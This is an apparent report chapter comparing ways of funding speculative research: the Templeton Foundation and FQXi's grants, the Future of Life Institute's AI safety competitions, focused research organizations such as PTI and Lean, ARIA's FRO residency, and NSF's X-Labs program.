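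In *Mila's Hugo Larochelle says academia can do what industry won't* (Hemmadi, 2025), Larochelle argues that academic researchers can still advance AI in ways companies will not, for example by working with ecologists and doctors. Those collaborations have obvious public uses, so they are easier to defend to a minister than research on existential risk.

The model offers much less to someone no university department would hire. They cannot hold a chair, and a job on an institute's own staff depends on sponsors and on governments that expect economic returns. A larger safety project also needs money from elsewhere. Mila raised nearly C$2 million in donations in 2024–25 for Bengio's work on AI safety and policy, and the British government hired Mila to deliver the International AI Safety Report, according to a contract notice on Find a Tender (2025). In March 2025 Bengio stepped down as Mila's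 scientific director to focus on safety, and that June he launched LawZero, a separate nonprofit that began at Mila.

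## The Templeton Foundation and FQXi: paying for big questions without a building

A patron can support speculative research without founding an institute by paying people for part of their time at the universities where they already work. Canada's AI chairs work partly this way. The John Templeton Foundation has done this on a larger scale, in subjects from cosmology to the medical benefits of forgiveness. It also gave two cosmologists money to do the same for the foundations of physics. Their Foundational Questions Institute (FQXi) has members, conferences and a grants programme, but no office or resident scientists.

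### A fund manager's foundation

John Templeton, a Presbyterian from Tennessee, became a billionaire by running mutual funds. In 1972 he created a prize for progress in spiritual matters and stipulated that it be worth more than a Nobel. He set up the foundation in 1987 to look for common ground between science and religion, according to Horgan's *The Templeton Foundation* (2006). Horgan had attacked the Santa Fe Institute a decade earlier and had since taken Templeton's money.

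The John Templeton Foundation's mission is now to support research and conversations that "inspire awe and wonder", according to its *Vision Mission Impact*. It had an endowment of $4 billion at the end of 2025, about three times that of the Institute for Advanced Study, and gave away $150 million that year. In its *Return of Private Foundation* for 2024, it reported $134.4 million in grants and $154.9 million in total charitable spending, or 4.6 percent of its assets at the start of the year.

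Physics gets only part of the John Templeton Foundation's funding. *Two funding paths from John Templeton Foundation* (2026), Arizona State University's guide for its own researchers, lists the life sciences, character, free markets, public engagement, and religion among the foundation's six funding areas. One grant that began in early 2025 gave a Cleveland hospital group $2.3 million for a project on love in health care, according to the foundation's *New Grants H1 2025*.

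The foundation has a permanent endowment but makes short grants. It prefers first projects of up to three years, and it generally renews a project only if other funders will cover more than half the cost. A team with a ten-year question therefore faces much the same deadline as it would with a government agency, and also has to find other funders.

### How FQXi began

Max Tegmark of MIT launched FQXi in October 2005, at a Templeton symposium for the physicist Charles Townes's 90th birthday. The Templeton Foundation was to provide about $6 million for grants over four years, according to Schwarzschild's *Foundational Questions Institute* (2005). A physics blog post, *$2 Million For The Nature of Time*, puts the total seed grant at about $8.8 million. The difference presumably paid for conferences, contests and running costs.

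Tegmark directed the institute with Anthony Aguirre of the University of California, Santa Cruz. In *The Foundational Questions Institute (Anthony Aguirre)*, Aguirre argued that national agencies prefer fairly proven methods likely to advance science along known routes. He thought this produced much excellent work but left out some of the most interesting questions. FQXi would pay for research that was "foundational", meaning it concerned the ultimate nature of reality, and "unconventional", meaning nobody would otherwise fund it.

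Under FQXi's bylaws, Tegmark and Aguirre made the scientific decisions on the advice of expert panels, and donors had no say over individual grants. Templeton's one condition was that the grants follow FQXi's charter. The charter reflected Templeton's interests, since it described the questions as relevant to theology and religious belief as well as to science.

### From open call to grant

FQXi's large grants begin with an open call, usually on a theme. Reviewers appointed by FQXi judge the initial proposals for relevance and for expected scientific impact per dollar. Applicants who pass may then submit a full proposal, which goes to more reviewers. According to FQXi's *FAQs*, a rigorous proposal that suits FQXi should generally be a poor candidate for the National Science Foundation (NSF).

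The grant goes to a university or other nonprofit, so a physicist without a post has to find an institution willing to receive the money. FQXi limits overhead to 15 percent of a project's direct costs, so a university gets at most $15,000 for hosting $100,000 of research. At the Santa Fe Institute's federal rate, it could get up to $57,000. Under FQXi's arrangement, the university pays most of the cost of the building and the accountants.

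FQXi also relies on other organisations for much of its administration. It directs many of its grants through a donor-advised fund, an account at a public charity that makes payments on the donor's advice. For one later programme, the John Templeton Foundation said that FQXi would run the call and select the proposals, while the Silicon Valley Community Foundation would check the recipients, send the money and handle the financial reports.

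Members can apply for small grants of up to $15,000 for travel, workshops and minor projects. To save on administration, FQXi removes ineligible or badly flawed applications and then holds a lottery. FQXi's *Fulcrum Grants* gives the rule:

chance of success ∝ 1 ÷ (C + P/2)

C is the amount a member requests and P is the total of the member's earlier small grants. A member who requests $5,000 and has never won is three times as likely to win as one who requests $10,000 and has already won $10,000. For a first-time applicant, doubling the request roughly halves the chance of winning, so asking for more than one needs gains little on average. The process is quick and hard to corrupt, but it does not select the best of the acceptable proposals.

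Anyone may enter the essay contests. The thirteenth, on whether life depends on quantum effects, offered $53,000 in prizes and drew 97 eligible entries. The rules in FQXi's *How Quantum is Life?* required entrants to rate some of one another's essays before an expert panel chose among the finalists. FQXi announced eight winners in February 2026. According to its *How We Make a Difference*, FQXi has more than 350 members and has held six international conferences for them.

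### What $29 million paid for

FQXi has run ten rounds of large grants, and the table covers seven. Physics Today's *Templeton Foundation awards grants for speculative physics* (2006) gives the figures for the first, and the figures for the others are totals of the awards in FQXi's *Zenith Grants*.

| Year | Theme | Grants | Total ($ million) | Average ($) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | First round | 30 | 2.2 | 73,000 |
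| 2015 | The physics of what happens | 22 | 2.0 | 91,000 |
| 2016 | Observers | 22 | 1.9 | 86,000 |
| 2018 | Agency | 24 | 2.0 | 83,000 |
| 2019 | Intelligence | 14 | 1.5 | 106,000 |
| 2019 | Information as fuel | 6 | 7.0 | 1,165,000 |
| 2020 | Consciousness | 20 | 1.8 | 90,000 |

The large exception in 2019 was a programme that funded laboratory work on how information can be turned into energy. It teamed experimenters with theorists, according to *Information as Fuel Grant Program* from the Templeton World Charity Foundation, another of John Templeton's charities.

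FQXi has awarded more than $29 million, including the small grants, to 650 researchers and outreach specialists, according to its *Support Our Work*. That would cover about 20 months of the Santa Fe Institute's spending at its 2024 rate. Some recipients work at independent institutes. Lee Smolin at Perimeter received $49,500 in 2020, and David Wolpert at Santa Fe received $118,100 in 2019.

FQXi counts more than 1,000 papers from its grants, though many of the authors also had other funding. Some results are easier to trace to its money. In 2021 it gave $10,000 towards a new journal, *Philosophy of Physics*, which is now publishing. It has also repeatedly supported tests of collapse theories, which try to explain why a quantum particle that can be in several states at once shows only one of them when someone measures it. In 2015 it gave Catalina Curceanu, an experimental physicist in Italy,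 $85,000 to run such a test. In March 2026 a team using XENONnT, a very sensitive particle detector, published tighter limits on one family of these theories, in work partly funded by FQXi. FQXi deserves some credit for supporting work on one question for eleven years with small grants.

It is less clear that nobody else would have funded this work. In *Foundational Questioners Announced*, the physicist Sean Carroll called the first list of winners very good but thought almost all of them could have got money from the NSF or another federal agency, perhaps with more difficulty. Researchers in other countries may have had fewer choices. Mile Gu told FQXi that no local agency in Singapore would support such foundational work. FQXi selected that testimonial, but his claim is specific enough to count as some evidence.

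FQXi now has little money to give. Its revenue fell from $11.7 million in 2018 to $292,410 in 2023 and $16,618 in 2024, according to the tax filings in ProPublica's *Foundational Questions Institute*. It ended 2024 with net assets of $1.2 million, enough to cover about two and a half years of deficits at the 2024 level. These figures exclude any money left in the donor-advised fund. The large grants are closed, and the latest small grants on its list date from 2023. Later sponsors, including the Fetzer Franklin Fund and the Gruber Foundation, have helped pay for essay contests. According to FQXi's *Programs*, the institute is raising money for future rounds of both large and small grants.

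### The scientists who said no

Templeton's scientific critics mostly object to what they see as its motives. The biologist Jerry Coyne (2011), in *Nature on Templeton*, stood by his description of the foundation as "sneakier than the creationists". He believes it pays for good science to give religion scholarly respectability. The philosophers Daniel Dennett and Massimo Pigliucci also refused its money. According to Religion News Service, Dennett objected that some of its projects were scientifically questionable.

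Carroll has given the most careful version of the objection. In 2005 he turned down a $2,000 fee to speak at a conference that Templeton sponsored, and the next year he chose not to apply to FQXi while Templeton was its only donor. In *On Templeton* (2013), a post on his blog Preposterous Universe, he wrote that there was little hard evidence of the foundation pressuring its grantees. He refused the money because he thought respectable scientists who took it lent credibility to the idea that science and religion lead to the same truth. He was still willing to work with organizations that accepted Templeton money, since he considered it "appropriately laundered" by then.

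FQXi gave Carroll $60,044 in 2015 and $60,203 in 2018. Accepting the grants was consistent with what he had written, and FQXi had other donors, so the money may not have been Templeton's. Still, the grants show how an intermediary can matter, since Carroll would not take a grant from the foundation but was comfortable with one from an institute it had started.

Aguirre answered the charge that Templeton was buying respectability by saying that the foundation had given a large sum to science without conditions and deserved any credit this brought. The physicist Freeman Dyson (2001), in *Science Religion Templeton Prize*, had already defended the foundation against the accusation that its prize was a bribe. He held that its main purpose was to turn religion into a progressive force, which scientists could support whether or not they believed. Dyson had won the prize the year before, so he was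 not a neutral judge.

### Findings and questions

Grantees have generally reported no interference. Even Freethought Blogs' *Buying science* (2011), whose author distrusts the foundation, notes that scientists interviewed by Nature found it fairly tolerant of results it would not have liked. A critic's concession is stronger evidence than a grantee's praise, although people who hope for another grant have a reason to avoid criticizing the foundation.

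Horgan gives some evidence of a subtler effect. At a Templeton conference at Stanford in 2003, several nonreligious scientists told him privately that they had not challenged the religious speakers for fear of offending them and their hosts. Two years later, he held a Templeton journalism fellowship in Cambridge that paid him $15,000. When he told a foundation official that he hoped humanity would outgrow religion, she replied that someone with those opinions should not have accepted the fellowship. Both stories concern how people behaved at events rather than the results of research, and Horgan kept his fee after publishing them. At another Templeton-funded meeting, the physicist Steven Weinberg was ruder about religion than Horgan had been.

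Other accusations rest on weaker evidence. *Templeton uses its wealth to debase philosophy* (2012), a post on Coyne's blog Why Evolution Is True, points to at least five theology projects in a Templeton programme on free will. Coyne suspected that the foundation had insisted on them but offered no proof. According to Evolutionary Psychology's *About the Templeton Foundation*, the writer Sunny Bains alleged cronyism because people with ties to the foundation tended to win its prizes. That may be a fair criticism of the prizes, but it has little bearing on whether a cosmologist's calculation is right.

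One way to test whether Templeton influences findings would be to compare studies of the same question with and without its money, and have readers who did not know the funder classify the conclusions. It would also help to know how often grantees publish results the foundation would not have wanted. At least one important case is a trial of prayer for about 1,800 heart-surgery patients, which Templeton helped to pay for and Herbert Benson and colleagues published in 2006. The prayers brought no benefit, and patients who knew that strangers were praying for them had slightly more complications.

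Funders' influence on questions is much easier to see, because they publish the subjects they will fund. For 2026, Templeton's physics programme will consider only experiments that look for physics beyond the Standard Model (the accepted theory of particles and forces) and searches for alien technology. Applicants must also make substantial use of AI, according to the John Templeton Foundation's *Mathematical & Physical Sciences*. A physicist who wants the programme to fund work on quantum gravity will have to wait or propose a different subject. The foundation has separately set aside more than $60 million over three years for research on the nature of intelligence.

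FQXi's awards show how applicants fit their proposals to such calls. John Barrow, a Cambridge cosmologist who had won the Templeton Prize in 2006, received grants for "Information about Information" in 2013, "the Physics of Events" in 2015, "Do Observers Matter?" in 2016 and "The Mathematics of Agency" in 2018. Each title matched the theme of its round. Samir Mathur of Ohio State University received a grant for "What is an event?" and, a year later, another for "What is an observer?"

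Barrow and Mathur may have changed their research to suit the call, or given the same research a new title, as the Future of Humanity Institute's staff had tried to do with their EU grant. One could find out by comparing their papers from before, during and after the grants with those of applicants who narrowly missed funding. If the winners changed subject and the others did not, the call changed the research. If the winners went back to their old subjects when the money ended, the effect was temporary.

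On present evidence, Templeton has probably had little effect on what physicists conclude but a real effect on what they propose to study. Most funders, including Citicorp at Santa Fe, also influence what researchers propose to study. Neither point answers Carroll's objection, which would apply even if every funded paper were correct.

### From cosmology to AI risk

In 2014 Tegmark and Aguirre helped found the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that aims to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Their co-founders included Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers who created Skype. Tegmark sits on the institute's board, according to InfluenceWatch.

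In January 2015 Elon Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial. The institute chose projects much as FQXi did, with an open call, two stages of proposals and a panel of expert reviewers. Nearly 300 teams applied. In July the institute announced about $7 million for 37 of them, an average of around $190,000 each, with some of the money coming from Open Philanthropy. The largest grant was $1.5 million for a centre on AI policy that Nick Bostrom planned at Oxford with colleagues at Cambridge. Other grants funded research on how machines could learn people's preferences by watching them and how AI systems could explain their decisions. Most of the money went to universities and a little to independent AI safety groups.

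It was one of the first sizeable grant competitions for AI safety research, a field that many AI practitioners still dismissed. A computer science professor could now justify safety work to their department by pointing to a competitive grant. The grants' effect is uncertain, because AI companies began hiring safety researchers over the next few years and would have drawn people into the field anyway. A second round in 2018 gave about $2 million to ten teams.

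In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum network, gave the Future of Life Institute cryptocurrency worth hundreds of millions of dollars. The institute has since funded doctoral and postdoctoral fellowships in AI safety for university researchers, as well as grants on governance questions, such as how to stop AI from concentrating power in a few hands. It also campaigns for regulation, so applicants now have to consider its public positions, as Templeton's applicants do.

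### Regranting compared with an institute

FQXi and the Future of Life Institute have both done regranting, which means passing on one funder's money as smaller grants to others. Regranting is quick. FQXi announced its first awards nine months after its launch, and the Future of Life Institute did so about six months after Musk's gift. The Institute for Advanced Study took three years to go from incorporation to its first working professors, though it was building an institution meant to last.

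Regranting is also cheap to run and easy to stop. FQXi had one paid officer in 2024, who received $163,864. It had also paid Aguirre to help direct it ($84,464 in 2021), but had stopped by 2022. A collapse in income like FQXi's would have closed the Santa Fe Institute, but FQXi had no resident research staff to dismiss because the researchers it funded worked for other institutions.

The low cost depends on universities, which pay the salaries and most of the overhead and still decide whom to hire and promote. FQXi normally recommends paying for only 15 to 40 percent of a scientist's time, partly because it fears that unconventional work will count against people in tenure decisions. A tenured physicist can use an FQXi grant to spend a day or two a week on the nature of time, but the grant does very little for a young physicist whom no department will hire. $90,000 would pay for a postdoc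 for little more than a year.

A regranter also has trouble building a team. FQXi's members meet at conferences, whereas Perimeter's postdocs spend years in the same building as people who disagree with them. Thirty grants of $73,000 could not have produced von Neumann's computer, which needed engineers working together for years. In 2020 FQXi did try to help start something more permanent, giving $196,232, its largest grant of that round, towards a centre for mathematical approaches to consciousness, but it needed Oxford to house the centre.

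## Focused research organizations: temporary teams with one technical goal

A focused research organization (FRO) funds a full-time team of scientists and engineers to work together for several years on one tool, dataset or method. FQXi's grants could not pay for such a team. The scientists Adam Marblestone and Sam Rodriques, who held fellowships at the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a Washington think tank, proposed the form in a 2020 policy memo. Rodriques recalled in FAS's *NSF Plans to Supercharge FRO-style Independent Labs* that they had recommended that funders provide five years of money at the start, and that the team close or turn into something else when the five years ended.

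Proponents of focused research organizations argued that some useful tools need more engineering than a university lab can supply and would earn too little for a company. *Focused Research Organizations* (Wu, 2023) attributes this gap to incentives, since academics get little credit for work in medium-sized teams or for projects unlikely to produce papers. A doctoral student needs a thesis and a postdoc needs papers, so neither has two years to spend making someone else's instrument reliable. A company could organize the team, but it would struggle to charge for a method that anyone may use.

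The standard example of such a tool is cheap DNA sequencing. *Field Notes on Moving Focused Research Organizations Forward*, Marblestone and Gamick's account of the model's first four years, reports that reading a million DNA bases cost more than $5,000 two decades ago and now costs less than a penny. The example shows how much a better tool can help a field, but it is weaker evidence that a nonprofit should build one, since competition between companies did much to lower the price.

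### Size, cost and control

Marblestone and Anastasia Gamick founded Convergent Research in 2021, a nonprofit that starts and supervises FROs. Schmidt Futures, the philanthropic organization of former Google chief Eric Schmidt and his wife, Wendy, supported the first two, E11 Bio and Cultivarium. Convergent Research now lists ten FROs in the United States, in fields from astrophysics to immunology. It has raised almost $400 million from more than 30 funders, according to its *About us* page.

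Convergent looked for projects that 10 to 30 full-time employees could finish in three to seven years for $20 million to $50 million. A team of 20 that spends $35 million over five years costs $350,000 per person per year, including equipment and premises. That sum would run the Santa Fe Institute for about two years at its 2024 rate of spending. Funding the team indefinitely at $7 million a year would require an endowment of about $156 million.

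Convergent's American FROs are its subsidiaries, which limits their independence. Convergent sits on their boards, deals with their funders and provides some of their human resources services, so it does much of what a host institution does. The scientists run the research day to day, but Convergent can press for a change of strategy or executives.

### From bottleneck to closure

Convergent first looks for a missing tool whose absence is delaying a lot of other research. Its staff interview scientists, hold workshops and commission technical reviews, then discard any project that an existing lab could do with more money. Marblestone and Gamick think there may be 100 to 200 suitable gaps. An earlier estimate, in Convergent Research's *Announcing our new collaboration with ARIA as an Activation Partner*, assumed 20 important fields with a few bottlenecks each, for a total of about 100. Both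 numbers are guesses, but either would be far more than Convergent can fund.

Next it needs founders. Convergent had already chosen proteomics, the large-scale study of proteins, when Marblestone approached Nikolai Slavov, a bioengineer at Northeastern University, in 2020. Slavov's laboratory had recently measured more than a thousand proteins in individual mouse stem cells. Planning and fundraising took until 2023, when Slavov and two researchers from the laboratory launched the Parallel Squared Technology Institute (PTI) near Boston. It had 22 staff by August 2025, according to McCarty's *How to Scale Proteomics*.

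Marblestone and Gamick worried that good scientists would not give up academic freedom, or the chance of a permanent job, for a temporary organization. They say this was less of a problem than they expected, and former heads of university departments have joined. However, they struggle to match large technology companies' pay for some senior posts.

Once funded, a team works through a series of technical goals and publishes as it goes, mostly in preprints because journals are too slow. It also looks for partners who can help build or distribute the product. Forest Neurotech, which is developing ultrasound brain devices, saved months of work by getting its chips from the company Butterfly Network. The climate nonprofit CarbonPlan packaged and distributed models for [C]Worthy, which studies carbon removal by the ocean.

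An FRO should plan its ending from the start. The product can move to a permanent nonprofit, a government body or a company, or the team can release everything openly and disband. Marblestone told FAS in December 2025 that a few FROs had become new nonprofits and the first major commercial spinouts would follow soon.

This last stage is the least tested. A new nonprofit has to find donors again, and software or a database needs maintenance for as long as people use it. When professors at the Institute for Advanced Study lost interest in von Neumann's computer, the university next door took it over. An FRO that has not found a similar institution to take over its work by its fifth year may leave behind a good tool with nobody to maintain it.

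### Results and targets

Most reports of what FROs have done come from the founders or from Convergent. The table sets those reports beside each team's aim.

| FRO | Aim | Reported so far |
|---|---|---|
| PTI | Analyse the proteins of thousands of cells at once | 27 samples in one run |
| E11 Bio | Map brain wiring at a hundredth of the cost | New mapping methods |
| Lean FRO | Better software for computer-checked mathematics | Software that AI companies build on |
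| EvE Bio | Map how drugs act on targets in the body | The largest dataset of its kind |
| [C]Worthy | Open tools for judging carbon removal by the ocean | A global atlas of how well one method would work |
| Forest Neurotech | Ultrasound devices for brain health | Devices in human studies |

PTI has the clearest numbers. Biologists identify proteins with a mass spectrometer, which sorts electrically charged molecules by mass and charge. To study several cells in one run, they attach a small "barcode" molecule to the proteins from each cell, so that software can match each protein to its cell. PTI developed a set of nine barcodes. Researchers often wait 30 to 60 minutes for one batch to finish before loading the next, but PTI also found a way to load three batches a few minutes apart. Software separates the overlapping signals by barcode, mass and time of arrival. With nine barcodes in each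 of three batches, one run can cover 27 samples.

Marblestone describes this as a 27-fold improvement in the cost-performance of proteomics, but the size of the gain depends on the baseline. McCarty gives the previous best as three barcodes, which would make the gain ninefold. McCarty also writes in the same article that existing methods could handle about a dozen cells at once, which would make the gain little more than twofold. The two baselines probably refer to different labelling techniques. Running more samples at once also does not cut costs proportionally, because someone still has to isolate and prepare every cell, and McCarty expects that step to become the main limit. Convergent paid for McCarty's reporting. The claimed gain would be more convincing if an independent laboratory ran PTI's method on its own samples and published the cost per cell.

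PTI next aims to profile cells at least another hundred times faster. McCarty suggests that profiling every cell in a human brain might then take only a few years, which seems much too hopeful. A scientist using older methods could study perhaps 100 cells a day. If PTI has already raised that rate tenfold and raises it another hundredfold, it would reach 100,000 cells a day. The brain has about 86 billion neurons, so one machine would need more than 2,000 years, and finishing in a few years would take about a thousand machines. PTI's own aim of covering every type of brain cell is far more realistic.

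E11 Bio is still working toward the hundredfold saving. Its method marks neurons with different combinations of proteins, so that software tracing a thin branch through brain tissue can check that it is still following the same cell. People now spend a great deal of time correcting such tracing by hand. In December 2025, Marblestone said only that the new methods could help make maps of whole mammalian brains affordable.

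Lean has the best evidence of outside use. A mathematician or an AI system writes a proof in Lean's formal language, and a small program checks that every step follows from the rules. Readers can then trust the result without trusting whoever wrote it. An AI system can also learn from the checker, which marks millions of attempted proofs without a human. Google DeepMind built its proof-writing system AlphaProof on Lean, and Convergent Research's *Call for Focused Research Organizations (FROs) in the UK* lists this among the achievements of its FROs. In November 2026, Latent Space's *The War Against Slop and an Emerging Weapon to Fight it* reported that AI and Lean were helping to automate proofs that software is correct, work that had traditionally required specialists.

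The FRO deserves only part of the credit for Lean's success, however. Leonardo de Moura started the project at Microsoft Research in 2013, ten years before the FRO began, and volunteers wrote most of its library of mathematics. The FRO's likely contribution is full-time engineering, such as making Lean faster and fixing its faults. Marblestone and Rodriques had this kind of work in mind, which would not get anyone promoted in a mathematics department. But Lean already worked and had enthusiastic users when the FRO began, so it is weaker evidence of whether an FRO can create a field's essential tool from scratch.

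### What the founders got wrong

Convergent at first copied the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, which writes specific numerical goals into its contracts. Marblestone and Gamick found that even engineering-heavy science was too unpredictable for this, because teams could not tell years ahead which goals would matter. Convergent's teams now keep one fixed overall aim and revise their near-term plans several times a year. They also decide in advance when to test the project's basic premise, and they consider stopping if it fails.

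This change is sensible, but it weakens one of the model's selling points. Milestones reassure donors because they can show that a team is behind, but a team that rewrites its goals every few months can always appear to be on course. Convergent says it holds teams to the most critical goals, but it also raises money for them and sits on their boards, so it has reasons to be patient. Outside reviewers at the stop-or-continue points would be a better check, and Convergent already uses them when it selects projects.

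Management was another weak point. Some founders were slow to make large decisions or reluctant to release work before it was perfect, and few had managed a growing staff. Convergent now recommends executive coaches for founders and wants teams to hire operational and technical leaders from industry early. Rodriques also warns about big egos, which are sometimes found in academia.

Teams that ran short of money found it especially hard to raise more. Convergent now pushes teams to plan lean budgets and secure as much money as possible before they start. It would also like funders to pay for a small first stage, in which a team tackles its hardest problem before anyone commits to the full budget. Rodriques strongly disagrees with founders who think money up front lets them ignore funders and put off publishing until the work is done, because dealing with funders and publishing both bring early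 criticism. FRO leaders therefore have to do more fundraising than the 2020 proposal implied when it recommended five years of money at the start.

Marblestone and Gamick also learned that a working prototype is not enough unless other scientists adopt it, so each FRO now recruits a committee of experts to help it find users.

Their account describes methods candidly but names no FRO that closed early or missed its main goal. Among about a dozen risky projects, some are likely to fail, and a description of one failure would help a new funder more than another general lesson. It may be too soon to identify failures, as most of the teams are midway through their planned terms.

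### The ARIA residency

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds research too risky for most public bodies, has tried to produce FROs on a schedule. It announced a partnership with Convergent in October 2024 (ARIA, 2024), and the two opened a call for proposals in early 2025, suggesting budgets of £10 million to £14 million over three to five years. In *One year of Activation Partners* (Shah, 2026), ARIA counts more than 90 proposals, and Marblestone and Gamick say nearly 100.

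Convergent Research used written proposals, interviews and a finalist day to choose five teams for a six-month residency that began in June 2025. Each participant could receive £20,000. The work took about 20 hours a week, so participants could keep their jobs while planning an organization that might never be founded. The teams interviewed likely users, held a workshop with others in their field and wrote a detailed technical plan. They presented the results that December in London at Convergent's *UK FRO Residency Symposium*.

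According to ARIA's *Innovator Circles, FROs, and a look into biological computation*, the five teams worked on brain connectivity, ecological forecasting, environmental data, heat-resistant algae for coral reefs, and hardware for governing AI. ARIA had planned to fund one or two teams and chose those working on brain connectivity and ecological forecasting. Convergent Research (2026) announced their launch on 21 April.

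The brain team became Meridial, which received £14 million to build a microscope system that can follow connections between neurons in living animals over time. The forecasting team became Echo Labs, which received £7 million to combine ecosystem measurements with machine-learning models, according to ARIA's *Designing organisations for unsolved problems* (2026). Both awards are below Convergent's American minimum of $20 million, and Echo Labs got less than the call had suggested. Shah calls the money "anchor funding", which implies other donors should add to it. If they don't, Echo Labs could have to raise money partway through the project, which Convergent now tries to avoid.

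ARIA did not choose the AI hardware team, but five teams were competing for only one or two places, so this is weak evidence against the idea. ARIA had also shown interest in the idea before, when it commissioned *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part II* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), which examines the technical options for such hardware.

The residency cost little compared with the organizations it produced. Even ten participants would have received only £200,000 in total, about 1 percent of the two awards. ARIA could compare five detailed plans before it committed £21 million. Getting from the announcement to two new organizations took 18 months, roughly half the time PTI needed.

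### Which AI safety work fits

Hardware for governing AI is close to an ideal subject for an FRO. The idea is to modify the specialized chips that train and run AI models, or the equipment around them, so that their owner can prove how they are used or the hardware enforces agreed limits. A data centre could then show a customer that nobody had tampered with a model, or a country could show that it was keeping to a treaty, without revealing everything else on its machines. *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, recommends developing this hardware through an FRO or a publicly backed programme modelled on DARPA.

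The work needs chip designers, cryptographers and security engineers on the same system for years. It has a definite product, which the team can test by paying skilled attackers to break it. Chipmakers have the expertise, but they have little reason to make their products easier to restrict, and rival governments would distrust a secret design. An FRO could publish the design for anyone to inspect, but it could not make anyone install it. Finding users would therefore be harder than in proteomics, and one large chipmaker's refusal could make a good design useless.

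Tools for proving that software is secure and shared datasets for testing AI models also suit an FRO. Evaluating each new model suits one less well because the work never ends. An FRO could build the testing software, but a permanent organization would have to run it. Some safety research also produces results that are dangerous to publish, such as ways around a model's safeguards, which conflicts with an FRO's purpose of giving its products away.

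Conceptual work fits the FRO model worst. RESI, the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence, wants to find precise definitions of safety and designs that can guarantee it, as cryptographers did for secrecy. It expects some proofs to show that a goal is impossible and force researchers to restate the problem. RESI would consider that progress, but an FRO that had to restate its problem in its third year would lose the reason for its budget and probably half its staff. Marblestone advises founders against proposing to "investigate a question," and Rodriques thinks open-ended institutes suit exploratory research better. Nick Bostrom's work on AI risk, which grew out of one chapter of another book, could hardly have begun as an FRO.

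Convergent Research plans to do more in this area. In August 2026 it was advertising for someone to build an "AI resilience portfolio". The person hired would have six months to decide which bottlenecks Convergent should pursue and to help at least one founding team work towards a plan that donors could fund.

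## The NSF X-Labs program: federal money for independent teams

Marblestone and Rodriques wrote their 2020 proposal for federal agencies, but philanthropists paid for the American FROs that followed. The National Science Foundation (NSF), a main funder of basic research at American universities, is now trying something similar with public money. It previewed the program as Tech Labs in December 2025, asked for comments, and launched it as X-Labs in May 2026, with up to $1.5 billion over ten years. Ruiz (2026) calls it the first program of its kind in the federal government in *A New Model for Science Funding*, an interview with the two officials in charge. According to The Scientist's *NSF Announces New Tech Labs Initiative*, the program departs from NSF's long practice of giving grants to individual researchers but does not replace those grants.

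### Watney's proposal and NSF's version

The name came from Caleb Watney of the Institute for Progress. In an early version of the proposal, rebuilding.tech's *Launching X-Labs for Transformative Science Funding*, Watney asked the White House to set up 20 labs by 2026 and give each $10 million to $50 million a year. The labs would use these long-term block grants to do risky basic science in fields such as biotechnology and materials. A later version, the Institute for Progress' *How X-Labs Can Unleash AI-Driven Scientific Breakthroughs*, raised the number to 25 and divided the awards into four types, including X01 for basic science institutions and X02 for focused nonprofits that build tools, as FROs do.

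NSF kept the name, independence and yearly sums from Watney's proposal, but its program has no equivalent of his X01 award. NSF wants teams to go beyond papers and datasets and turn early concepts into "commercially viable platforms ready for private investment". A new Institute for Advanced Study could have applied for X01 but would have nothing to enter in NSF's competition. An FRO would fit better, though FROs usually give away what they build, and investors may not want a product anyone can copy.

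The choice of directorate probably explains much of this. X-Labs belongs to NSF's Directorate for Technology, Innovation and Partnerships (TIP), which Congress created in 2022. TIP's head, Erwin Gianchandani, told Ruiz that the directorate focuses on moving breakthroughs from the lab to market, and that Congress wanted it to experiment with new ways of funding research.

When X-Labs launched, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, encouraged all federal research agencies to follow NSF's example. *Science* (2026), a July White House policy report unrelated to the journal, recommends that agencies put individual scientists ahead of "legacy institutions" and support more kinds of research organization.

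### How a team gets paid

NSF pays for X-Labs through "other transactions", federal agreements that are exempt from most of the usual rules for grants and purchasing. Officials negotiate the terms with each team. The table lists the main terms, as reported in R&D World's *NSF's $1.5 billion X-Labs initiative promises flexibility but leaves key questions unanswered*.

| Phase | Length | Money for each team | What the team does |
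|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nine months | Up to $1.5 million in total | Forms the organization and plans the project |
| 1 | 24 to 36 months | $10 million to $50 million a year | Carries out the project, with senior staff full-time |
| 2 | 24 to 36 months | $10 million to $50 million a year | Continues on the same terms |

Under NSF's solicitation, teams first submit a written proposal, and NSF may then invite them to give an oral presentation. In phase 0, which was due to start in December 2026, teams earn payments by producing a list of milestones for phase 1, a budget, a governance plan and a plan for who will own any inventions. NSF decides which teams continue after phase 0 and again after phase 1.

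Adam Russell, who runs X-Labs and has worked at DARPA and two similar agencies, told Ruiz that phase 0 gives teams time to work out what their lab should look like. Teams also have to make some technical progress. Russell quoted a DARPA saying about taking the funder "from disbelief to doubt". An FRO costs roughly $350,000 per person per year. At that rate, $1.5 million would pay for about six people for nine months, which is enough to test the riskiest assumption in their plan but not to build much. Convergent Research has asked funders to pay for this kind of small first stage.

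Any responsible American organization may apply for phase 0. A university can lead the team during that phase and plan to spin the lab out later, according to HxSTEM's *The Institute for Progress and Science*. NSF assesses whether a team is independent enough but has no firm rules for this. One TIP adviser said a team could satisfy every listed factor and still have a problem that the list doesn't cover. Citizens of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea cannot hold senior posts, even if they are also citizens of another country.

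In July NSF had still not written the criteria for choosing phase 1 teams, and officials said they would share them with the phase 0 teams later. They also could not say how much of the budget a team could spend on laboratory facilities. Some of this vagueness is sensible in a new program, since rules that suit a quantum hardware team may not suit biologists. But a professor deciding whether to leave a tenured job would want to know how NSF will choose teams nine months later.

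### Five topics and $150 million a year

NSF chooses the topics. In May it invited proposals on scientific instruments for sensing and imaging, and on the components that connect quantum computers and other quantum systems. In September it added "Computation at the Limit of Physics", "From Sequence to Function" and a topic on AI for physical systems, which it has since renamed "Super Intelligence for Physical Systems". It opened the calls for these three one at a time between September and November. None of the five topics is about AI safety, though in September NSF asked the public to suggest more. By 3 December NSF had not named any selected teams on its website.

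The budget will support only a few labs:

$1.5 billion ÷ 10 years = $150 million a year

That pays for three labs at $50 million a year or 15 at $10 million. Watney's 20 labs would have cost between $200 million and $1 billion a year, so NSF's whole program is smaller than the cheapest version of his.

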